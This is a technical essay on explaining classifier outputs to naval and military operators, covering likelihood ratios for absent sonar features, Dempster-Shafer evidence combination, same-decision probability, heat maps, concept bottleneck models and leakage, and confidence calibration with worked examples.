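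For the sonar contact, suppose that an enemy disguises half of its mines so well that the software never finds a straight-edged shadow on them. In a good view, the chance of finding the shadow on a mine drops from 0.9 to 0.45. The ratio for not finding it rises from 0.125 to 0.69, and the probability of a mine after a failed search is 0.89 instead of 0.60. The missing shadow is now much weaker evidence, but it is still evidence for a rock. It would be evidence for a mine only if mines showed straight-edged shadows less often than rocks do, and for that the enemy would have to disguise more than about 78% of its mines. In Warren's argument, the absence of sabotage could never be evidence for saboteurs, because people who are not saboteurs commit no sabotage at all.

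A classifier whose detection rates came from undisguised exercise mines would show 0.60 here, which might lead an operator to wrongly dismiss a mine.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the features are independent within each class. Among mines, for example, knowing that one feature is present must not make another more or less probable. Features from the same image are often not independent, because a disguise or murky water may hide several of them at once.

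The simplest classifier of this kind, naive Bayes, treats all features as independent. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) shows that if one feature repeats another, naive Bayes gives their shared value twice the influence it should have. If the two features found in our example were the same measurement under two names, with a true ratio of 8, the odds should be 2:1 (a probability of 0.67), but counting both gives 12:1 (0.92).

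Absent features can also be counted twice. If the list had one row for "straight-edged shadow" and another for "regular shadow outline", a single irregular shadow would mark both as absent. Multiplying the 12:1 odds by 0.125 twice instead of once would give a mine probability of 0.16 instead of the correct 0.60, and the label would change from mine to rock.

*Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* acknowledges that naive Bayes does well on many data sets that seem to contain strong dependencies between features. But these dependencies can make the winning class's probability far too high without changing which class is most probable, and the operator sees that probability and the rows that seem to justify it.

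One fix is to leave out features that largely repeat others. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead weigh each feature given the ones already counted. After finding no straight edge, the software would compare how often the outline is also irregular among mines without a straight edge and among rocks without one. If those shares are 0.8 and 0.95, the irregular outline has a ratio of 0.84 and lowers the probability of a mine only from 0.60 to 0.56. The total is the same whichever feature comes first, but the first gets most of the weight, so the rows can make it look more important than it is. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also allow a group of features to have one combined weight. A single row for the shape of the shadow would avoid the problem.

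### How Horizon separated ignorance from disbelief

A probability of 0.5 can come from strong evidence on both sides or from no evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory, called evidential reasoning in its applied form, distinguishes these cases by letting software assign belief to a set of classes without dividing it among the individual classes.

The total belief is always 1. Suppose a sonar image justifies assigning 0.6 to "mine", 0.1 to "rock" and 0.3 to "mine or rock", where the 0.3 represents ignorance. The belief in a mine is then 0.6. Its plausibility is 0.9, the most that further evidence could justify by moving all the undecided belief to "mine". An unassessed feature puts all of its belief on "mine or rock", whereas a feature that is absent in a good view moves belief to "rock".

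*A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 1997) describes Horizon, a prototype that applied this theory to contacts heard by a submarine. A sonar supervisor has to combine engine tones, periscope sightings, radar emissions and intelligence reports, which may each narrow down a different attribute. Horizon stored 16 sets of attributes and the links between them, which its developers took from reference works such as *Jane's Fighting Ships*. For example, the Oberon class of submarine was linked to Australia and Canada, two diesel engines and one propeller shaft. A report of two diesels could therefore support all the two-diesel classes as a group, without anyone having to guess how to divide the belief among them.

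For each possible classification, Horizon displayed the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the uncommitted belief. These categories are similar to the Navy's lists of support, counter-evidence and unknowns, but Horizon also showed the amount of each.

To handle unreliable sources, Horizon had the operator rate each one as certain, probable or possible, and discounted its report by 0, 20 or 40% respectively. The software moved the belief this removed to the set of all classes, so doubt about a source increased ignorance without counting as evidence that the contact was something else. For example, if a "probable" source gave 0.9 to a submarine, the submarine kept 0.72 and the other 0.18 became uncommitted.

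Discounting matters because Dempster's rule, the usual way to combine two reports, can give absurd results. The rule multiplies the reports' beliefs, discards contradictory combinations, and scales up the rest. For example, one report might give 0.99 to class A and 0.01 to class C, while another gives 0.99 to class B and 0.01 to C. C is the only class that both reports give any belief to, so the combined result is that the contact is certainly C. With a 20% discount on both reports, A and B get 0.44 each and C gets less than 0.01.

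Other rules treat the contradiction differently. If one source gives 0.6 to "mine", the other gives 0.5 to "rock", and both leave the rest undecided, their contradiction is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

| Rule | Mine | Rock | Mine or rock | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster: discard the contradiction | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | – |
| Yager: treat it as ignorance | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | – |
| Smets: keep it separate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

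Mansell thought the Smets rule might suit military work best. Its "unknown" means the true class may not be on the list. Operators could learn that a high value has three possible causes: conflicting evidence, a vessel missing from the database, or a vessel deliberately masking its signature. A high value is useful as an alarm, but the operator still has to find out which cause applies. *Generalized proportional conflict redistribution rule applied to Sonar imagery and Radar targets* (2008) compared rules on real data and found that the choice of rule can also change the label.

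In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) object that Yager's rule leaves a pilot with little to act on. Their software instead moves the conflicting belief to smaller sets of aircraft types with similar features. It identified eight types with 88% accuracy on data they generated themselves.

None of this shows that operators do better with Dempster-Shafer displays. Mansell tested Horizon on a small synthetic data set and reports running times, but he gives no accuracy figures or comparison of operators with and without it. He also suggests that operators discount the sources by default and, if the result is inconclusive, repeat the calculation without discounting. This seems unwise because it removes doubts about the sources when those doubts are preventing a firm answer.

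Mansell chose evidential reasoning because it deals naturally with reports at different levels of detail. He did not claim that probability theory could not do the job. An ordinary Bayesian display can also distinguish ignorance from conflict if it lists the weights for and against each class. Anyone who has to act on a Dempster-Shafer result also needs a probability. The usual conversion divides the uncommitted belief equally, so a contact with no evidence gets a 0.5 chance of being a mine, even where only one contact in five is a mine. The base rate therefore has to be included as separate evidence, and the display should still show the uncommitted belief.

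### Whether another look could change the label

An unassessed feature is worth collecting if the result could change what the operator does. Suppose the odds are 12:1 in favor of "mine" and the vehicle could go back for a good view of the shadow. Even if the shadow had no straight edge, the odds would only fall to 1.5:1 and the label would still be "mine".

However, the operator's decision could change. If accepting a wrong label is four times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the operator should accept only when the probability is above 0.8. A failed search would lower the probability to 0.60. The chance of a failed search is 12/13 × 0.1 + 1/13 × 0.8, or about 0.15, so the chance that the decision stays the same is about 0.85. With a poor view, the decision would be certain to stay the same, because neither result could bring the probability below 0.8, so the vehicle might as well carry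 on.

Researchers call this figure the same-decision probability. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, show that it can help people decide when to stop collecting evidence and what to collect next. They also note that it is very hard to compute.

Features can change the label together even when none of them would change it alone. Suppose the vehicle also carried a magnetometer that gives a signal for 80% of mines and 10% of rocks. If it gave no signal, the odds of a mine would fall from 12:1 to 2.7:1, and the label would still be "mine". If the straight edge were also absent, the odds would fall to 1:3 and the label would become "rock". The chance of both being absent is about 7%. Software that checked the features one at a time would report that no feature could change the label.

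Whether the second pass is worth making also depends on the loss it incurs. Suppose rejecting a correct label incurs a loss of 1 and accepting a wrong one a loss of 4. Accepting the label now has an expected loss of 1/13 × 4, or 0.31. If the operator first gets a good view of the shadow and accepts the label only if the edge is straight, the expected loss falls to 0.15, not counting the pass itself. The pass is therefore worth making if it adds a loss of less than about 0.15, or 15% of the loss from rejecting a correct label. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes a model of the same choice in medicine, in which a doctor treats the patient if the probability of disease is above an upper threshold, withholds treatment if it is below a lower one, and orders a test if it is in between.

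These calculations need a probability for every feature, which image classifiers do not normally provide. Burnett and colleagues define hard confidence as the probability that the prediction would stay the same if all the missing values came in, and they estimate it directly by hiding parts of complete training images. They distinguish it from soft confidence, the probability that the prediction is correct. They present the question behind hard confidence as new, although work on the same-decision probability had addressed much the same question years earlier.

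Burnett and colleagues tested the direct estimate of hard confidence on photographs of faces with the top or bottom half hidden. They compared it with a slower method, which filled in the hidden half 30 times with an image generator, ran a classifier on each version, and fitted a probability distribution to the 30 predictions. The slower method estimated hard confidence from that distribution because simply counting predictions over so few versions would be too noisy. It took about 5,465 seconds for one photograph, compared with 0.9 seconds for the direct estimate. For blond hair, the direct estimate was off by less than 1 percentage point on average after calibration, about as good as the slower method. For smiles, it was off by 7 points, compared with 1.4 for the slower method, and the predictions themselves were also less accurate. A fast estimate may be good enough for some features and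 poor for others. Burnett and colleagues leave the consequences of errors and the resources needed to collect data to future work.

An operator could also mistake hard confidence for the chance that the label is right. A classifier might be split evenly between mine and rock and still have a hard confidence of 1, because none of the missing features could help tell them apart. The wording of an explanation can encourage this mistake. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) gives an example of deciding whether a patient smokes, and calls the same-decision probability of 83.88% the "decision confidence". Someone who saw only that phrase on a screen could easily think there was an 84% chance that the patient smokes.

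## Getting named features from a neural network classifier

The calculations above were for software that checks for each feature separately and reports the result. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which instead pass an image's pixels through many layers of arithmetic, with settings learned from labelled examples, and return a score for each class. None of the thousands of numbers in between has a name such as "straight-edged shadow". A designer who wants an evidence display has to supply the names, and then check that the named features are related to the label.

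### Heat maps and missing parts

The usual way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, which colours the pixels that most influenced the label. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) defines a heat map as an ordered set of locations in the image, with the most relevant first. A part that is not in the image has no location, so there are no pixels to colour. The map may leave an aircraft's wing dark because the wing has no engine ("absent"), because the engine is visible but did not influence the label ("observed"), or because a cloud hides the engine ("not assessed").

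*User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues, describes a Raytheon prototype from 2022 that had related problems with aircraft in satellite images. The prototype was meant to explain classifiers whose inner workings are hidden. It used a second, open network as a stand-in and drew the stand-in's heat maps with Grad-CAM, a method that traces a class score back to the network's last image-processing layer. The stand-in was trained to count engines, from zero to four. Some maps sensibly highlighted the wings, tail and engines, but others highlighted a single wing, irrelevant features, or the edge of the picture, where there was hardly any of the aircraft. Another stand-in, trained to count tail fins, produced few highlights and did not seem to be working. A more basic flaw was that the developers trained the stand-in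 on the data set's own labels instead of another classifier's outputs, so the maps could explain only the stand-in.

A map of the right network can be more useful. Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAHD*, built a classifier for ten types of ground vehicle in radar images, with a display that marked the most influential pixels in red and listed the most probable classes. It was right 99.2% of the time on a standard data set. The red pixels were mostly on the vehicle and its radar shadow when the classifier was right, and often on the background when it was wrong. Wijeratne and colleagues describe one of the errors as highly confident, but the two wrong labels they show scored only 46% and 27%, and the correct one scored 53%. Three examples are also too few to establish how often red pixels on the background accompany errors. They advise against depending solely on the classifier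 when it has misclassified something, but an officer cannot know at the time that it has. The officer could, however, notice red pixels scattered over empty ground and doubt the label for that reason.

Heat maps remain common in this field. *Towards Explainable Visual Vessel Recognition Using Fine-Grained Classification and Image Retrieval* (Karus, Schwenker and colleagues, 2024) applied them to 137 classes of military vessel, and researchers have tested them with users in mine hunting. *Explainable underwater target recognition models* (Xu, Jia and Qin, 2025) reviews explanation methods for sonar. But a heat map can mislead even about parts that are in the image. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) warns that some methods tend to highlight strong edges whether or not the label depends on them. In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*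 (2020), a photograph of a chihuahua produced almost the same map for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and "tennis ball". The strongest edges in a sonar image are usually those of the echo and the shadow, so maps for "mine" and "rock" might look just as similar.

This blind spot is serious because networks do use missing features. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. On images without one, the heat map for the label "no green pixel" highlighted pixels of other colours, because there was no green pixel to highlight. They found the real reason by drawing the map for the same label on images that did contain a green pixel, where that pixel showed up as evidence against the label.

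Hesse and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each internal unit, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In a network called VGG19, patches chosen to suppress the unit reduced its average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches reduced it only to 2.68. The units were therefore responding partly to the absence of what the patches showed. In the examples the researchers examined, the absent feature often belonged to a closely related class. For instance, a unit that mattered for Border collies was less active when the image contained features of Leonbergers.

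In a third experiment, on skin images, every benign lesion in the training data had a coloured patch beside it. Hesse and colleagues trained one network with a penalty for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. It then recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, apparently because it still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. Penalising that too raised the 17% to 43%. A developer who checked only the ordinary heat maps could have thought the first penalty had solved the problem.

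These methods show which absences matter to a network in general. Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed "pertinent negatives" in 2018 to explain the label on a single image. The software searches for the smallest addition to the image that would change its label. A handwritten 4 with an open top might become a 9 if a stroke closed the top, so the absence of that stroke supports "4". If adding a lifting lug would change a sonar contact's label from "rock" to "mine", the absence of a lug supports "rock". A display could list the missing lug as evidence for the label, whereas the missing straight edge in the earlier example counted against the label.

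It is hard to decide what counts as adding something. As Hesse and colleagues point out, Dhurandhar and colleagues' image tests used only black-and-white digits, where a black pixel means that nothing is there. In natural images, black pixels can carry meaning. In sonar images, for example, a dark area may be the shadow that reveals a mine. The smallest addition that changes a network's label may also be scattered pixels that no operator could name.

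### Separate detectors and a class template

A designer can avoid these problems by building the list outside the classifier. Each class needs a template that states its expected features and the views in which they should be visible, and each feature needs a detector. Software compares the detectors' results with the template. It can also check the view first and mark a feature "not assessed" if the angle is wrong or something blocks it.

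Training the detectors normally requires people to mark every feature on thousands of images. Vision-language models, which are trained on both images and text, can reduce this work because a user can describe a feature in words. Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues (2024), in *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models*, used one to find unexploded bombs and shells on runways from drone footage. They gave it short written descriptions and example pictures of six types of munition that it had not been trained on. At a low confidence threshold, it labelled 68% of 410 objects correctly, but it recognised only about 10 of 36 artillery shells. They had described the shells as bullet-shaped and olive to brown, and other munitions in the test had similar shapes and colours.

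This system takes a whole description and returns a label, so it does not report which part of the description failed to match. To produce a list of features, the software has to query each one separately. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared three models' answers with existing annotations on photographs of birds and celebrities and on computer-generated shapes. In the table, the first number is precision, the share of reported features that were present, and the second is recall, the share of present features that the model reported.

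| Model | Birds | Faces | Generated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, which scores how well a phrase fits an image | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.32, 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO, which locates what a phrase describes | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.64 |
| LLaVA, which answers questions about an image | 0.92, 0.66 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.13, 0.13 |

LLaVA was usually right when it reported a feature of a bird, but it missed about a third of the features present. An evidence display would show each missed feature as "absent". These figures are averages, so the miss rate for a particular feature could be much higher or lower. Debole and colleagues suspect that the generated shapes caused trouble because they look unlike the models' training images, and sonar and radar images would probably cause trouble for the same reason. They left larger models for later work because those need more computing power.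 Newer models may well do better, but a navy would still have to measure their miss rates on data from its own sensors.

A missing feature is weaker evidence when the detector often misses that feature, just as it is when the view is poor. Suppose that 95% of mines and 10% of rocks have a straight-edged shadow, and that a detector falsely reports one on 5% of contacts without it. Starting from the earlier odds of 12:1, an "absent" result lowers the probability of a mine to 0.66 if the detector finds 90% of straight-edged shadows, but only to 0.83 if it finds 66%. An operator who required a probability of 0.8 would reject the label in the first case and accept it in the second, although the screen showed "absent" in both.

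Even if the detectors were perfect, their list of features would describe the contact without explaining the label, because the classifier might have based the label on something else. The list could still expose a wrong label, as a second observer could. But if the screen presented the list as the reason for the label, an operator might think it explained the classifier's output when it only showed that two separate systems agreed.

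### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two stages. The first scores the image on each named feature, or concept, and the second works out the label from those scores. The designer needs training images marked with both classes and features. The output for a sonar contact might be "mine, 0.92", with "hard echo, 0.99" and "straight-edged shadow, 0.08" underneath. An operator who disagrees with a feature score can change it and see whether the label changes.

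The second stage is often a weighted sum, which makes it easy to calculate how much each feature contributed. An absent feature, with a score of 0, adds nothing to the sum, so a chart of contributions would show an empty bar for it however important it was. The display should instead show how much higher the score for "mine" would have been with the feature present. The feature scores also don't show whether a feature was absent or couldn't be assessed. A score of 0.5 could mean a half-straight edge or a shadow too blurred to judge, so the designer still needs a separate check of whether the view was clear enough to assess the feature.

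Designers can train the stages separately or together. In separate training, the second stage learns from the true features that people marked. In joint training, a setting called λ determines how much accurate features matter compared with accurate labels. "Hard" models pass only a yes or no for each feature to the second stage, whereas "soft" models pass a probability.

A model can predict the correct label from incorrect features. Debole and colleagues built several bottleneck models using vision-language models in place of human annotators. One of them identified the gender of celebrities slightly better than a model trained on human annotations, scoring 0.99 against 0.95 on a standard measure, even though its features were much less accurate. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) explains mathematically why this can happen. If a network describes each image with d numbers, and a weighted sum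 of those numbers can separate the classes, then with high probability so can a weighted sum of enough random "concepts". The number of concepts needed grows only in proportion to d. A model could therefore separate mines from rocks using meaningless scores with plausible names.

### Information hidden in the scores

Even when the model identifies every feature correctly, the scores can carry extra information, a problem called leakage. For example, a soft model might score "straight-edged shadow" at 0.97 on one contact and 0.81 on another, and the screen would mark it as observed on both. But the first stage may have learned to give the higher score when the texture of the sand suggests a mine, and the second stage may have learned to use that difference to choose the label. The operator would then see the shadow as evidence for a label that depended on the sand.

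One test for leakage is to replace all of a model's feature scores with the true values and see whether its labels get worse. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) did this with three pairs of models in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. The models in each pair looked almost equally accurate by the usual measures. The last column shows how far label accuracy after the replacement fell short of what a second stage trained on the true features could achieve.

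| Data | Feature accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | 0.993 and 0.995 | 0.990 and 0.991 | 0.000 and 0.301 |
| Images of flat shapes | 0.993 and 0.992 | 0.965 and 0.965 | 0.000 and 0.139 |
| Images of solid shapes | 1.000 and 1.000 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.000 and 0.674 |

The two models in the last row differed only in λ, which was ten times lower for the second. Both had feature and label error rates of zero, to three decimal places, but the second model relied so heavily on hidden information that correcting its feature scores ruined its labels. On a display that lets operators edit the evidence, as Siegel and Lindeman's map icons did, an officer who corrects a feature may therefore make a leaky model's label worse. A model whose labels hold up when its scores are corrected may still leak, particularly if it was trained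 with corrected scores.

Parisini and colleagues therefore also measure leakage directly, by comparing how much the score and the true feature reveal about the label:

leakage = (information in the score − information in the true feature) / total uncertainty about the label

If the true feature removes 30% of the uncertainty about the label and the score removes 45%, the leakage is 0.15. Negative results count as zero because they indicate a poorly learned feature rather than leakage. A similar measure covers the information each score carries about the others. Across eight data sets, the correlation between the first measure and the shortfall after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so that measure is informative but can't replace correcting the scores and checking the result.

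A low leakage score, which means the features carry little hidden information about the label, can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, with one training run for each. A standard bottleneck model had an average leakage of 0.052, and two designs with richer feature representations had 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth had only 0.002, but this was because it predicted the label directly from the image without using its features.

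Hard models prevent this kind of leakage because they pass on only a yes or no for each feature, which removes the difference between 0.97 and 0.81. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc solution. Using a hard model can also make the labels much less accurate if the list of features leaves out something important. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy features cover, so training may push hints about this into the score for tumour grade. Removing those hints would make the model recommend the wrong treatment more often, but keeping them means that a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

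Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having because real lists of named features are nearly always incomplete. He trained two models to identify birds from an incomplete list of 22 named features. The strict model used only those features, and the other also used 500 unnamed values from the image. He trained the second model to keep getting the label right when the true features replaced its own scores. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the strict model, and its named features were almost as accurate. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted features for each species, compared with 4.45 for two strict models trained from different random starts. Without the training with true features, the overlap was only 2.0.

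This is a good case for allowing extra information, since an operator gains little from a tidy explanation of a label that is wrong half the time. It is a weaker case for showing the 22 features alone, because the gain of almost 26 points comes from values with no names, which an operator cannot check. The second stage of this model is a weighted sum, so a display could add a row for "other image evidence" and show how much it contributed. If that row outweighed all the others, the operator would know that the named features explained little of the label.

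### Checking the list against the classifier

Navies that want to explain their existing classifiers without replacing them with bottleneck models can use concept activation vectors. A developer collects images that show a feature and images that do not, runs both sets through the network, and records the activity in one layer. The vector is the direction in that layer that best separates the two sets. The developer can then shift the network's activity slightly in this direction and see whether the score for "mine" rises. Repeating this for many mine images shows how sensitive the class is to the feature. How far the activity produced by a contact's image lies in that direction gives a rough estimate of whether the feature is present.

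This requires hand-labelled examples and can only test features that someone has thought of. If all the examples of straight-edged shadows are mines, the vector may also represent "mine" in general. Stramandinoli and colleagues note that other methods find recurring patterns in a network automatically, but a person may not be able to make sense of them. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that explanations added after training are not always faithful to how the network reached its label. They instead built a network with traceable concepts, which would again mean replacing the classifier.

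A common test of an explanation's faithfulness is to remove the features it ranks as most important. *FACE* (2025) describes two versions. In concept deletion, accuracy should fall quickly as the tester removes the top features from the network's internal representation. In concept insertion, accuracy should recover quickly as the tester adds them back to a blank representation. Removing features inside the network avoids having to remove parts of the image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains that many image networks cannot process an image with a hole in it, so the tester has to fill the gap. In a sonar image, a black filler could look like a shadow and affect the classification.

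*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind on birds. The model was right 76.46% of the time with all its named features, and its accuracy was the same with only the five that contributed most to each prediction. A screen that showed only those five would omit the missing features an operator needs to see in order to doubt the label, because the top contributors are the features that support it. Getting the same label with five features also does not prove that the others had no influence. Testers should therefore also remove the top five and compare the effect with that of removing five others at random.

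A different approach is to transplant features from one image to another. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of software that detects faked images, split the network's internal description of each image into concept values and a remainder, then combined one image's concept values with another's remainder. The network's prediction for the combination matched its prediction for the image that supplied the concepts 87.34% of the time, which suggests that these values carried most of the information the network used. But if the network chooses only between real and fake, many pairs would match by chance. Adding or removing concepts could also correct 99.8% of the detector's errors, which shows that the concepts can change a label, but not that they caused the original errors.

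Some features may fail even when the average over all features is good. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tested explanations of medical images based on either outlining structures or a vision-language model. The outlining method was more faithful for lesions in several data sets, while the vision-language method gave particularly consistent results for blood vessels. A sonar display could likewise be faithful about echoes but not about shadows. Its designers would need to test each row separately on sonar images, and leave out the rows that fail or mark them as a second opinion.

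## Confidence scores and what operators do with them

The confidence score beside a label comes from a different calculation than the list of features, so a display with faithful features can still carry a misleading number. The last layer of a neural network gives each class a raw score, which can be any number. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

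score for a class = e^(its raw score) / sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

Suppose the raw scores for the sonar contact are 4.0 for mine, 1.1 for rock and 0.6 for other debris. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score gives 54.6, 3.0 and 1.8, which add up to 59.4. Dividing each by that total gives softmax scores of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03.

The formula does not ensure that 92 of every 100 such labels are correct. Training pushes the network to give the true class a high score on its training images, and a network that has learned those images too closely may give equally high scores to new images that it gets wrong. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, show a pair of photographs with the same top score, although one label was right and the other wrong. In another such pair, both scores were close to 1. They then gave the classifier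 altered copies of each photograph, such as mirrored, slightly blurred or grey versions. The scores stayed fairly steady for the correctly labelled photographs but changed a lot for the others. A small second network that used all these scores detected errors better than earlier methods. A sonar display could run a similar check in the background, but only with alterations that could occur at sea. Mirroring a sonar image, for instance, may put the shadow on the wrong side of the object.

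### Measuring and correcting calibration

To measure calibration, a developer runs the classifier on contacts that divers have already identified. The developer sorts the labels into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of correct labels. An invented test with 1,000 contacts might give these results:

| Score band | Labels | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
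|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of labels in each band. Here it is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.10, so the scores are ten percentage points too high on average.

The average can hide a much larger error in one class. Suppose the top band contains 400 "rock" labels, of which 360 are correct, and 100 "mine" labels, of which 60 are correct. Overall, 84% of the labels in the band are correct, but a "mine" label with a score of 0.96 has only a 60% chance of being right. Scores can also have a low calibration error without helping anyone choose which labels to check. If the classifier gave every label in this test a score of 0.74, the error would be zero, because 74% of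 the labels are correct, but no label would appear more doubtful than another.

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfident scores. The software divides every raw score by the same number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. The developer tries different temperatures on a separate set of identified contacts and keeps the one that gives the true classes the highest probability overall. With a temperature of 2, the raw scores for the sonar contact become 2.0, 0.55 and 0.3, and the score for "mine" falls from 0.92 to 0.71.

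Temperature scaling does not change the label, because dividing all the raw scores by one number keeps them in the same order. If there are only two classes, the ranking of contacts from most to least certain also stays the same, so scaling cannot make right and wrong labels easier to tell apart. It can help the operator choose the right cutoff. Someone who accepts labels above 0.8 would accept this one at 0.92 and reject it at 0.71.

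### When mines are rarer than in the training data

A classifier trained and tested on equal numbers of mines and rocks may be perfectly calibrated on that data. A score of 0.95 then corresponds to odds of 19:1 that the object is a mine. Since the odds before seeing the image were 1:1, the image's likelihood ratio is 19. At sea, the odds are that ratio multiplied by the prior odds of a mine in the survey area.

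| Share of mines among contacts | Odds before the image | Probability of a mine at a score of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1:1 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 5 | 1:4 | 0.83 |
| 1 in 10 | 1:9 | 0.68 |
| 1 in 100 | 1:99 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1:999 | 0.02 |

Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.95 to 19% of mines and 1% of rocks. Among 10,000 contacts in this area, 100 of them mines, 19 mines and 99 rocks would get this score, so the real probability that a contact with this score is a mine is 19 out of 118, or about 0.16. For that probability to reach 0.95, the classifier would have to give a score of about 0.9995, which a display with two decimals would round to 1.00.

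A contact with a 0.16 chance of being a mine may still deserve a closer look, since the average contact in the area has only a 0.01 chance. But an operator who expects 95 of every 100 such contacts to be mines, and finds only 16, may start to ignore alerts, including correct ones. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) describe this "cry-wolf" effect in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*.

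The software can correct the score if someone supplies the share of local contacts that are mines, but a crew searching for mines does not know that share. If it could be anything from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500, the probability that the same contact is a mine ranges from 0.28 to 0.04. It may be better to show the likelihood ratio and the assumed share separately, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues did with their weights of evidence, and let the operator change the share.

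This correction works only if mines and rocks look the same as they did in training. On a seabed with more mine-shaped boulders, the classifier might give 0.95 to 5% of rocks instead of 1%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 19 to 3.8, and the probability of a mine in the area with one mine per hundred contacts would be about 0.04. Calculating the new ratio requires identified contacts from that seabed. Operators also have to adjust their trust as conditions change. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue that people need to keep readjusting their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other sources.

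### Turning scores into confidence levels

Some displays replace the numerical confidence score with a level such as "high" or "low". *Confidence-Aware Ship Classification Using Contour Features in SAR Images* (Al Hinai and Guida, 2025) presents a way to do this for satellite radar images of bulk carriers, container ships and tankers. Its classifiers used 13 measurements of a ship's outline, such as its length, the number of points where it curves inwards, and the brightness along it. Very bright reflections can distort the outline, so software usually caps the brightness first, but the best cap varies from image to image. Al Hinai and Guida used five caps, which gave five slightly different outlines of each ship, and trained a version of the classifier for each cap.

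They measured the uncertainty of each version's answer by its entropy:

entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all classes)

where p is the score for a class. Scores of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 give an entropy of 0.33, while an even split between three classes gives the maximum of 1.10. Entropy takes all the classes into account. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 0.69, whereas 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04, although the top score is the same. Like the top score, though, it does not show why the classifier is unsure.

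Al Hinai and Guida averaged the five entropies for each ship and fitted a bell curve to the averages. Ships whose average was more than one standard deviation below the mean got high confidence, those between that point and the mean got moderate confidence, and the rest got low confidence. On one set of images, high-confidence labels were about 16 percentage points more accurate than moderate-confidence labels for one type of classifier and about 7 points more accurate for two others. When they used a single version instead of five, the gap was about 3 points for two of the types, and for the third, moderate-confidence labels were slightly more accurate than high-confidence ones.

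The averaging helped, but the confidence levels are relative. If the averages follow a bell curve, about 16% of labels will get high confidence, 34% moderate and 50% low, however good or bad the classifier is. An operator would therefore have no warning that a worse classifier's "high" labels were less reliable, so the display should give the measured accuracy for each level. Al Hinai and Guida also found that wrong labels with high confidence tended to belong to ships whose outlines were clear but probably resembled those of another type. All five versions can agree on the wrong label for such a ship.

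### Rejecting every doubtful label

In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that updated an aid's confidence with pilots who used the aid, which was based on a neural network, to detect and handle in-flight icing. One group saw a graph showing whether the aid's current confidence was high, variable or low, while the other knew only its overall reliability. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that pilots who saw the graph were less prone to automation bias. But many of them reported disagreeing with all low-confidence advice, which led them to reject some good advice.

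The effect of this strategy is easy to calculate for the classifier in the first example, which labelled 80 of 100 contacts correctly. Suppose its labels divide like this:

| | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 57 | 3 |
| Low confidence | 23 | 17 |

An operator who rejects every low-confidence label without looking at the sonar image catches 17 of the 20 errors, more than operator A or B. But this operator also rejects 23 correct labels and makes only 74 right decisions, compared with 80 for someone who accepts everything. Sensitivity (d′) is 1.60, almost the same as for A and B, who examined every contact. An experimenter who wants to know whether people added any judgment of their own therefore has to compare their d′ with the d′ from following the confidence score alone.

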